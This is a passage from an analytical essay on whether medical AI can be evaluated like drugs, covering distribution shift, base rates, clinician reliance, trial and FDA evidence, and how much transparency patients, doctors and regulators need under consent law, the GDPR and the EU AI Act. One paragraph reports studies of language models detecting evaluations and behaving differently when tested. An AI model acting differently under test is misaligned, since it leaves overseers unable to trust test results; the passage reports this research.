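Comparing a patient with the training data helps only if the doctor compares the right things. She would probably think of age, but might not think of the lighting in the room where a nurse took the photograph. "Distribution shift" is a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it is used on. Blackman and Veerapen quote the objection that, although researchers often claim that the effects found in drug trials carry over to ordinary practice, an AI model may do badly even at another hospital in the same city.

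The usual example comes from Thailand, where Google Health installed a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in eleven clinics. Genin and Grote (2021), in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, report that the system accepted only high-quality images. Staff took many of the photographs in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of all images. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to come back another day, and poor internet connections caused further problems.

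The system refused to grade the bad photographs, which is not quite the same as giving wrong answers in a new place. An accuracy test on the photographs it accepted would have missed the problem. Genin and Grote point out that a trial could miss it too, if researchers counted only patients whose photographs the system graded. Well-equipped clinics, and probably richer patients, would then be over-represented. Drug researchers address this with intention-to-treat analysis, counting everyone assigned to a treatment, including those who never received it.

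A system that gives wrong answers without warning is more dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the pattern hard to notice.

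Blackman and Veerapen reply that failures of this kind reflect the quality of the algorithm and its data, and that people can identify them if developers are open about how they built the system. That is largely right, since people can discover that a room is too dark without a heat map. But knowing what a model responds to can help. Ratti and Zuchowski imagine a model that diagnosed Covid-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell. As the virus changed, those symptoms might have become less common. Someone who knew that the model relied on them could have predicted that it would get worse, rather than having to wait for its mistakes.

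### The same test in two clinics

A result can mean different things in two clinics even if the system works equally well in both. Suppose a test flags 90% of people who are ill (90% sensitivity) and clears 90% of people who are healthy (90% specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 people tested in each clinic.

| | One in ten is ill | One in a hundred is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
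| Healthy people flagged | 90 of 900 | 99 of 990 |
| Positive results that are right | 90 of 180 (50%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |

If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of people who are ill, the share of positive results that are right is

sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

The figures are realistic. Sánchez cites a trial of 900 people with diabetes, in which a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. By the same formula, about 51% of its positive results would be correct if one patient in ten had the disease, and about 9% if one in a hundred did.

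If a doctor moved from the first clinic to the second and trusted positive results as much as before, she would alarm many healthy people. To avoid this, she needs to know how common the disease is among her patients. An explanation of the system's reasoning would not help, because the reasoning is the same at both clinics.

A drug's usefulness also depends on the base rate. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks. Among 1,000 people with a 10% risk, it prevents 25, but among 1,000 people with a 1% risk, it prevents only two or three, and side effects may be just as common. Doctors therefore reserve some drugs for people at high risk. Hospitals could limit an AI test to suitable patients for the same reason, so the effect of the base rate does not weaken the comparison between AI and drugs.

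### The people who use the system

Cinà and colleagues think the comparison with drugs is misguided because medicine already requires different levels of understanding for different tools. Only specialists may operate a radiography machine, for example, because it can fail in ways that its users need to control. On this view, a complex AI system is more like the machine than like a pill.

The example shows that users need training, but not necessarily that they need explanations. A psychiatrist learns to recognise the signs of lithium poisoning without knowing how lithium works. Similarly, doctors could learn that a model does badly on dark photographs without knowing why, if tests had revealed this.

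Training may not be enough, however. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice was sound. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial did not measure how much it helped. In another experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The experiment included far more errors than a real system would make, but it shows a weakness in the comparison with radiography, because an operator can often see that an X-ray is blurred, while a wrong rating looks the same as a right one.

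Genin and Grote argue that a trial of medical AI also tests the people who use it. The system usually offers a second opinion, which a doctor may ignore, so its effect on patients depends on how the doctor responds. They cite a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which AI support helped less experienced clinicians considerably and experienced ones only slightly. Experienced clinicians who had been confident in their diagnosis did worse with the AI, because they rarely changed their minds and tended to be misled when they did. A trial with mostly junior doctors would therefore exaggerate the benefit for a hospital with mostly senior ones.

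When Genin and Grote wrote, only seven randomised trials of AI-assisted care were complete, and most had enrolled between four and eight clinicians. With so few clinicians, chance could easily put all the senior doctors in one group. Genin and Grote recommend deciding at random for each patient whether the doctor gets AI support, so that researchers can compare each doctor's results with and without it.

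Concealing the treatment is harder in an AI trial than in a drug trial, where the control group can take a dummy pill. In one trial of AI for finding growths in the bowel, the researchers gave the control group a sham system that flagged bubbles and faeces. Genin and Grote object that this compares AI support with distraction, which would make the AI look better than it is. They suggest that a hidden human expert could supply the alerts instead, although researchers would then learn only whether the AI was better than a colleague. They also recommend longer trials, because doctors may try harder when they first compete with a machine and later come to rely on it or ignore it.

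Doctors who use AI may lose skills. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced specialists, which compared the bowel examinations they did without AI before and after their centres introduced it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months may explain the drop. If AI did cause it, AI differs in this respect from a drug, which is unlikely to make doctors worse at treating patients who don't take it.

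An accurate system may also do little for the doctors who consult it. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This is partly like an effective drug that fails to help patients because they do not take it. Trials can measure both kinds of failure, as long as researchers test the AI system with its users.

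### How much AI has passed such tests

Few medical AI systems have undergone a trial as thorough as MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial described earlier. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The 12% fall in interval cancers is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

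Even with such high specificity, most women the programme called back did not have cancer. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and the specificity implies about 15 false alarms per 1,000, so roughly 30% of the women called back had cancer.

MASAI tested radiologists working with a particular system in a single national programme, as Genin and Grote recommend. But the researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how often screening found cancers that would never have caused harm. The software has also changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data, reports that the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. The update looks like an improvement, but in a programme like MASAI it would change which scans a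 second radiologist reads, and no randomised trial has tested that change.

Most authorised systems have much less evidence behind them. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 AI devices on the FDA's list. Public documents reported a clinical study for 505 of them, and only 12 of those studies were identifiably randomised. The true number may be higher, because about half of the reports did not state the design. For 218 devices, the documents stated that there had been no clinical study.

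The main reason is that the FDA regulates these systems as devices rather than drugs. Of the 903, 97.1% went through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This does not always require a clinical test.

Based on figures from Windecker and colleagues, manufacturers had recalled 7.5% of devices without a reported clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The difference may not be due to testing, because two-thirds of the recalled devices included a physical component, compared with about a quarter of the rest.

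A later count found even less evidence about patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of 1,357 authorised devices to registered trials, not all of them randomised. Only three of these trials had a main measure such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The researchers found trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they probably missed some that academics ran independently.

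More trials are appearing. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviewed 54 randomised trials published up to January 2026 and classed 40 as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative. Most drugs in development fail, so this share of positive trials may be misleadingly high. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that researchers seldom publicise disappointing results. Many AI trials also measure accuracy or time saved, which are easier to improve than health. A patient who trusts an AI device because the FDA authorised it, as he might trust a drug, probably assumes it has passed tests that most such devices have not passed.

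### Systems with no single use

The arguments so far concern AI with a specific medical task. London would limit each system to the tasks on which it has passed its tests. But a general-purpose model can interpret a blood test, draft a complaint and write software. It has no single indication, and no set of trials could cover everything people ask of it.

An AI system also changes too quickly for long trials. Andreoletti, Senkalfa and Blasimme, in *Ongoing and planned Randomized Controlled Trials of AI in medicine*, found 127 such trials on an American register in February 2024, with an average planned length of 35 months. Developers of general-purpose models release new versions every few months, so a trial of that length would usually report on a model that most people had stopped using. The trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians already has this problem. Developers can repeat tests after every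 update, and *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* describes AI trials designed to allow for updates and renewed checks. Repeating tests is manageable for a model that grades photographs of the eye, since the developer can run each version on the same photographs, but it is much harder for a model with thousands of uses.

Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, as people in drug trials sometimes do because researchers are watching them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading language models distinguished records of tests from records of ordinary use better than chance, though not as well as people did. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that detecting a test could distort the results in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being tested,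 or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Researchers have not settled how much this matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In another experiment it describes, researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then restored its normal behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. Researchers may need to examine the workings of such models before relying on their test results, which weakens the claim that tests make this examination unnecessary.

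The comparison with drugs fits best when a fixed system does one task with a measurable result, and hospitals use it much as researchers tested it. AI-supported mammography comes close, at least for the version and kind of programme in the trial. The comparison can also fit AI screening for diabetic eye disease in clinics with suitable cameras and lighting. It is weaker for sepsis alerts, which a hospital should test on its own patients before relying on them. It is also weaker for systems that choose treatments, because they may give some groups of patients bad advice even when their average results are good.

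The comparison with a drug fits worst for a general-purpose assistant that answers whatever a patient asks. Developers can make such a model more like a drug by restricting it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes Prof. Valmed, which in 2025 became the first tool built on a language model to receive European approval as a moderate-risk medical device. It uses a version of ChatGPT to search a selected database of medical guidelines and literature for answers to clinical questions. A trial could test such a tool in a defined role, but a good result would not show that patients could trust the underlying model with other questions.

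## How much transparency is the right amount, and for whom?

In *Trust in AI*, Afroogh and colleagues list the "optimal level of transparency" among the themes of research on distrust. A hospital can disclose several unrelated things about one model, so its transparency doesn't fall on the single scale, from too little to too much, that this phrase suggests. Whether the hospital should disclose each thing depends on what the information is for and who will read it.

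### What people can know about a system

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency in programs that even expert users struggle to follow. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule a program uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a single run of the program, including the data and hardware involved.

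People can understand the general rule a system follows, its code, or what happened in a particular run without understanding the other two. Creel describes cosmologists who ran the same model through two standard software packages and found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed, although researchers knew the mathematics. On telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can corrupt stored data in flight, and nobody could discover this by reading the code. An engineer can trace every number in a small neural network from the image to the final classification and still not know what general rule the network has learned.

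The mammogram model could go wrong at each of these levels. It might have learned to respond to the make of scanner, a programmer might have made a mistake in the code that converts image files, or a technician might have uploaded another woman's scan. A log of that day's run would quickly show the wrong upload, but not that the model responds to the make of scanner.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates understanding how a model works from receiving a rationale afterwards. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take the inputs and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton illustrates how a rationale can help without describing those calculations by comparing the user of a model to a PhD student who asks her supervisor where to submit a paper. She would learn little from the name of a conference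 alone, but reasons would help her combine the supervisor's knowledge with her own, even though they would not reveal how the supervisor's brain works.

Being able to step through a model is also a matter of degree. A decision tree that asks each patient ten yes-or-no questions can contain 1,023 different questions. A patient could follow the ten that applied to her, but hardly anyone could take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore argues that decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a very deep tree. Creel adds that following one path is not the same as understanding the system. A patient who checked her ten questions would know how she got her result, but not whether the tree gave other patients absurd results.

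Systems therefore cannot always be ranked by transparency. If one company publishes its code and another gives a reason for each result, neither has disclosed more overall.

### What the disclosure is for

The right amount of transparency may depend on whether developers want to raise trust or to get people to follow good advice. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 programmers to accept or reject software changes with help from an AI reviewer. The programmers saw the AI's recommendation alone, the recommendation with comments, or the recommendation with comments and notes on the most important lines of code. Trust was highest with the fullest version (3.99 out of 5), but the programmers agreed with the AI most often (89% of the time) when they saw the recommendation with comments and no notes. The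 difference between the two fuller versions was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so this pattern may be due to chance. If it is real, the extra detail may have made the programmers trust the system more while also giving them more to disagree with.

Getting people to trust AI only when they should is harder still. In Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 752 people played hiring managers and judged job candidates with advice from a language model. For the second half of the task, they received an extra rating of each candidate's personality and were told that the AI did not have it. They then agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning from it, 81.3% if they saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% if they saw reasoning about three times as extensive. Showing reasoning made people defer more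 to the AI even though they knew it lacked important information, and showing more reasoning made little further difference.

The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points among people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 among those who saw the brief version and 15.0 among those who saw the extensive one. Part of this difference may arise because people who saw reasoning were already slightly more accurate before they received the rating. On these results, a designer who wanted users to agree with the AI could show either brief or extensive reasoning, while one whose users knew things that the AI did not might show none.

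The content of an explanation can matter more than its length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Longer explanations raised their estimates even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were much weaker than today's, but briefly stating how uncertain an answer is probably still helps more than adding another paragraph of argument.

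Someone appealing against a decision needs less information than an engineer looking for a fault, but Lipton argues that an explanation helps with an appeal only if it makes claims that could be shown to be false, and if the decision changes when they are. "Your blood test showed a high bilirubin level" meets the first condition, because the laboratory may have mixed up the samples, but "The system considered your overall clinical picture" does not.

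Preventing manipulation and protecting privacy are also reasons to disclose less. Lipton notes that people can improve their credit scores by requesting higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same, which doesn't make them any better able to repay a debt. If a lender published its exact formula, more people would do this and the score would predict repayment less accurately. The thyroid prototype described earlier helps clinicians by showing them similar past cases, but a patient in a small town who saw those cases might recognise a neighbour from an age, a sex and a rare disease.

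### Kizilcec's experiment

The best-known evidence that people can receive too much transparency comes from a 2016 experiment in an online course. In Kizilcec's *How Much Information?*, 103 learners submitted an essay, graded it themselves and received grades from other learners. An algorithm combined these grades and corrected for harsh or careless graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned learners to see one of three versions of the result, then measured trust on a scale from 0 to 6 by averaging four ratings, including how fair and accurate the process seemed. A learner counted as disappointed if her final grade was more than two points below the one she had given herself.

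| What learners saw | Disappointed | Not disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the algorithm adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of this, plus the original grades and adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Explaining the procedure restored some trust among disappointed learners, but also showing them the raw grades removed it again. Kizilcec suggested that the grades confused people or reminded them of a result they thought unfair. He concluded that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency.

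That advice is more definite than the data justify. Each cell of the table probably represents 15 to 20 people. If half of the learners in the middle group were disappointed, a rough 95% confidence interval for the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 runs from −0.1 to 1.5, so there may have been no rise. The interval for the later fall runs from 0.1 to 1.8. The procedural explanation also closed the gap between disappointed and satisfied learners partly because satisfied learners who saw it trusted the system less (3.70 compared with 4.18), though Kizilcec treats the differences among satisfied learners as noise.

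It is also doubtful that the experiment varied the amount of transparency. The middle version described a fair procedure, while the fullest one also showed that some fellow learners had given a low grade. A longer description of the procedure might have had a different effect.

The closest later test suggests the opposite. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, built a fake dating site that promised 227 single people five top matches and then delivered two, five or ten. Participants received no explanation of the algorithm, a short one or a detailed one. When the site delivered only two matches, the detailed explanation increased trust the most, whereas Kizilcec would have expected the extra detail to reduce it.

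According to the abstract, detail also helped when the site delivered more than it had promised, and a concise explanation was better when it delivered exactly five matches. Penn State's press release about the study, *To explain or not?*, instead says that a simple explanation was enough for people who received ten matches and that people who received five needed none. The two accounts agree only about disappointed users. The study had nine versions of the site, with about 25 people in each, so the finer distinctions are probably not reliable.

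Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, gave 81 computing students information about an AI grader, including its accuracy on each question and the number of past answers it had been tested on. Another 74 learned only that an AI would grade them. On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 and the others at 0.59, but the informed students were no more willing to let it grade a real test. The information was closer to a trial result than to an explanation, so test results may also change people's opinion of a system without making them more willing to depend on it.

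Other research separates access to an algorithm from an explanation of it. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a database of replications, records a 2025 attempt to repeat an experiment on automated decisions by public bodies. The replication confirmed that explanations raise trust but, unlike the original, found that access matters too. FORRT classes the outcome as mixed.

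These experiments suggest that people let down by a system pay more attention to what they are told about it, which may raise or lower their trust depending on what they read. The experiments do not identify a best amount of transparency that designers could apply elsewhere.

### One model, four audiences

*Transparency as Answerability* (2026) proposes describing a system's transparency separately for each role, based on what information exists, how it flows and what a person in that role can access. It deliberately leaves out whether that person would understand the information. For the mammogram model, access and understanding both matter. The table lists what four people need from it.

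| Audience | Needs | Would burden or mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | That a model read her scan, how often women with this result turn out to have cancer, what happens next, what else she could choose | A heat map, accuracy statistics without a plain meaning, an account of neural networks |
| Doctor | How the model performs on patients and scanners like hers, where it tends to fail, which part of this scan it marked | The code, or a fluent justification that reads equally well for right and wrong ratings |
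| Developer | Training data, code, logs of individual runs, the details of every known error | Average accuracy alone, or explanations simplified for doctors |
| Regulator | Test plans and full results, performance by age and ethnic group, a record of updates and failures, power to inspect | A few explanations chosen by the company, or code without test results |

Patients' needs are easy to underestimate. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose system gives a spot on a patient's lung an 87% chance of being cancer and colours the region it focused on. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist realises she cannot say. She could at least explain what the 87% means. If the system is well calibrated, about 87 of every 100 spots with this score are cancer, so the patient needs further tests soon but should not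 treat cancer as certain.

More technical detail would probably not help this patient. Ankolekar cites research in which too much technical information led patients to defer to the doctor instead of weighing the decision themselves. Between 22% and 58% of people in EU countries report difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, and many well-educated people struggle with medical probabilities. An exhaustive explanation could therefore leave a patient less involved in her care than a short one would.

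Developers want far more transparency, but not all the time. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of people who build systems from several language models, one participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something unexpected happens. Another valued step-by-step records for letting people return to the point where a conversation went wrong. A system for developers can therefore run silently as long as it keeps records that someone can search later.

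How much explanation a doctor needs depends on the task. In *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine*, Raghupathi (2026) would require full explanations for cancer treatment and complex diagnoses, brief reasons for alerts such as sepsis warnings, and only performance checks for software that books appointments. In an emergency such as a cardiac arrest, Raghupathi would have the system withhold its explanation, because reading it could delay treatment.

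This scheme is sensible, but it shows that the stakes alone cannot determine how much transparency is right. Few decisions have higher stakes than those in a cardiac arrest, yet the team has little time to read explanations. They could learn during training how the system works, and review a record of its advice the next day. Much of the argument about overload concerns information that arrives at the wrong moment, and a hospital can often solve that problem by providing the same information at a better time.

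### How medicine decides what to tell patients

Doctors faced a version of this question long before AI, because they cannot tell a patient everything about a treatment. American states are divided between two legal standards for informed consent. The professional standard requires a doctor to disclose what responsible doctors would normally disclose. The reasonable-patient standard requires her to disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider important.

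The United Kingdom moved to a standard based on what patients would want to know in 2015, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, and there was a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor did not mention this, partly because she thought that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the child was born with severe disabilities. The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this patient would.

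Neither standard usually requires an account of the mechanism. A patient deciding whether to take lithium needs to hear about blood tests, kidney damage and the signs of poisoning, since any of these might change his mind. A theory about which enzyme lithium blocks would change few people's minds. If he asks how the drug works, his psychiatrist should say that nobody is sure, and his consent will still be legally valid.

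The two standards would treat AI differently. Under the professional standard, a radiologist need not mention the model if most radiologists don't, however much her patients would like to know. The reasonable-patient standard is better at least in basing disclosure on what patients would want to know. It also allows for differences between patients, since the model's involvement is material to a woman who has told her doctor that she distrusts AI.

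Raghupathi argues that patients cannot give meaningful consent without explainability when deep learning plays a substantial role in their care. But the article lists three things patients increasingly want to know: whether an algorithm influenced the diagnosis, what information it considered and how certain it was. A hospital could answer all three questions even if the model is a black box. For instance, it could know that the model received four images and the patient's age without knowing how the model used them.

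A good objection to applying this rule to AI is that consent law developed around treatments, while the mammogram model gives advice. Doctors often cannot explain how a treatment works, but they can usually explain why they recommend it for a particular patient. As Chan pointed out, a psychiatrist can do this for lithium. A black box that recommends a treatment does not provide that explanation, and patients do ask for it before they agree.

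The objection is stronger for some systems than for others. The woman called back after her mammogram is consenting to further tests, and can weigh their risks as she would for any other test. She can also ask how often women who are called back turn out to have cancer. A patient whose doctor proposes chemotherapy because a system ranked it first is in a worse position, because an error rate would not tell her whether the system took account of her weak heart. To decide, she needs the reasons for the recommendation and the alternatives the system ranked lower, though she still does not need a description of the network.

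Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues reach a similar position in their review of Singapore's rules. They think patients do not necessarily need explainability to trust a tool or make informed decisions, as long as professionals can justify relying on the tool and its use fits the patient's values. They limit this claim to trust and the patient's experience, and accept that explanations also serve auditing, error analysis, appeals and legal accountability.

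### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals more directly with the people a decision affects. It lets people subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a right to an explanation or only to a general description of the system. Blackman and Veerapen found the same dispute in the medical literature.

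The EU Court of Justice largely settled how much explanation EU law requires for automated decisions about people on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the agency's automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling her how far changes in her personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

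The judgment also covers companies that claim an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The Court's suggestion works better for a credit score than for a scan. An applicant can understand that she would have passed if she had paid two bills on time, and a liver patient could learn how a lower bilirubin level would have changed his place in the queue. But telling a woman which pixels of her mammogram would have had to be darker for a different result would not help her.

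The GDPR right to an explanation will not cover most patients, because it applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a doctor usually makes the final decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their claim to an explanation. But in 2023 the Court held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose doctors nearly always follow a model, though medical judgement is less mechanical than most lending.

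Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision, even if the decision was not fully automated. Ankolekar treats this as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of medical recommendations. But the article covers only systems with certain listed uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and emergency triage. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, not because its use is listed. The woman with the mammogram may therefore have no claim under Article 86, although a patient whom a triage system gave low priority might.

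The Act does more for her radiologist. It requires all high-risk systems, including medical devices, to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and to come with instructions that cover accuracy and known limits. These requirements are close to what the table lists for doctors.

The Act's timetable is less settled than its text. The version adopted in 2024 scheduled most duties for the listed uses to begin in August 2026, and those for products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these high-risk requirements to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. In March 2026 Ankolekar still described the obligations as phasing in through 2027.

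Ankolekar points out that neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation would be in a clinic. The ruling on credit scores helps, but it concerned a customer who wanted to know why she had been turned down, and a patient usually wants to know what to do next. Ankolekar would judge explanations by whether patients can use them. After an appointment, a patient should know what the system recommended, how confident it was, where it performs badly and what the alternatives are. A hospital could meet this standard with a black box, but it still couldn't tell a patient why the system had identified cancer.
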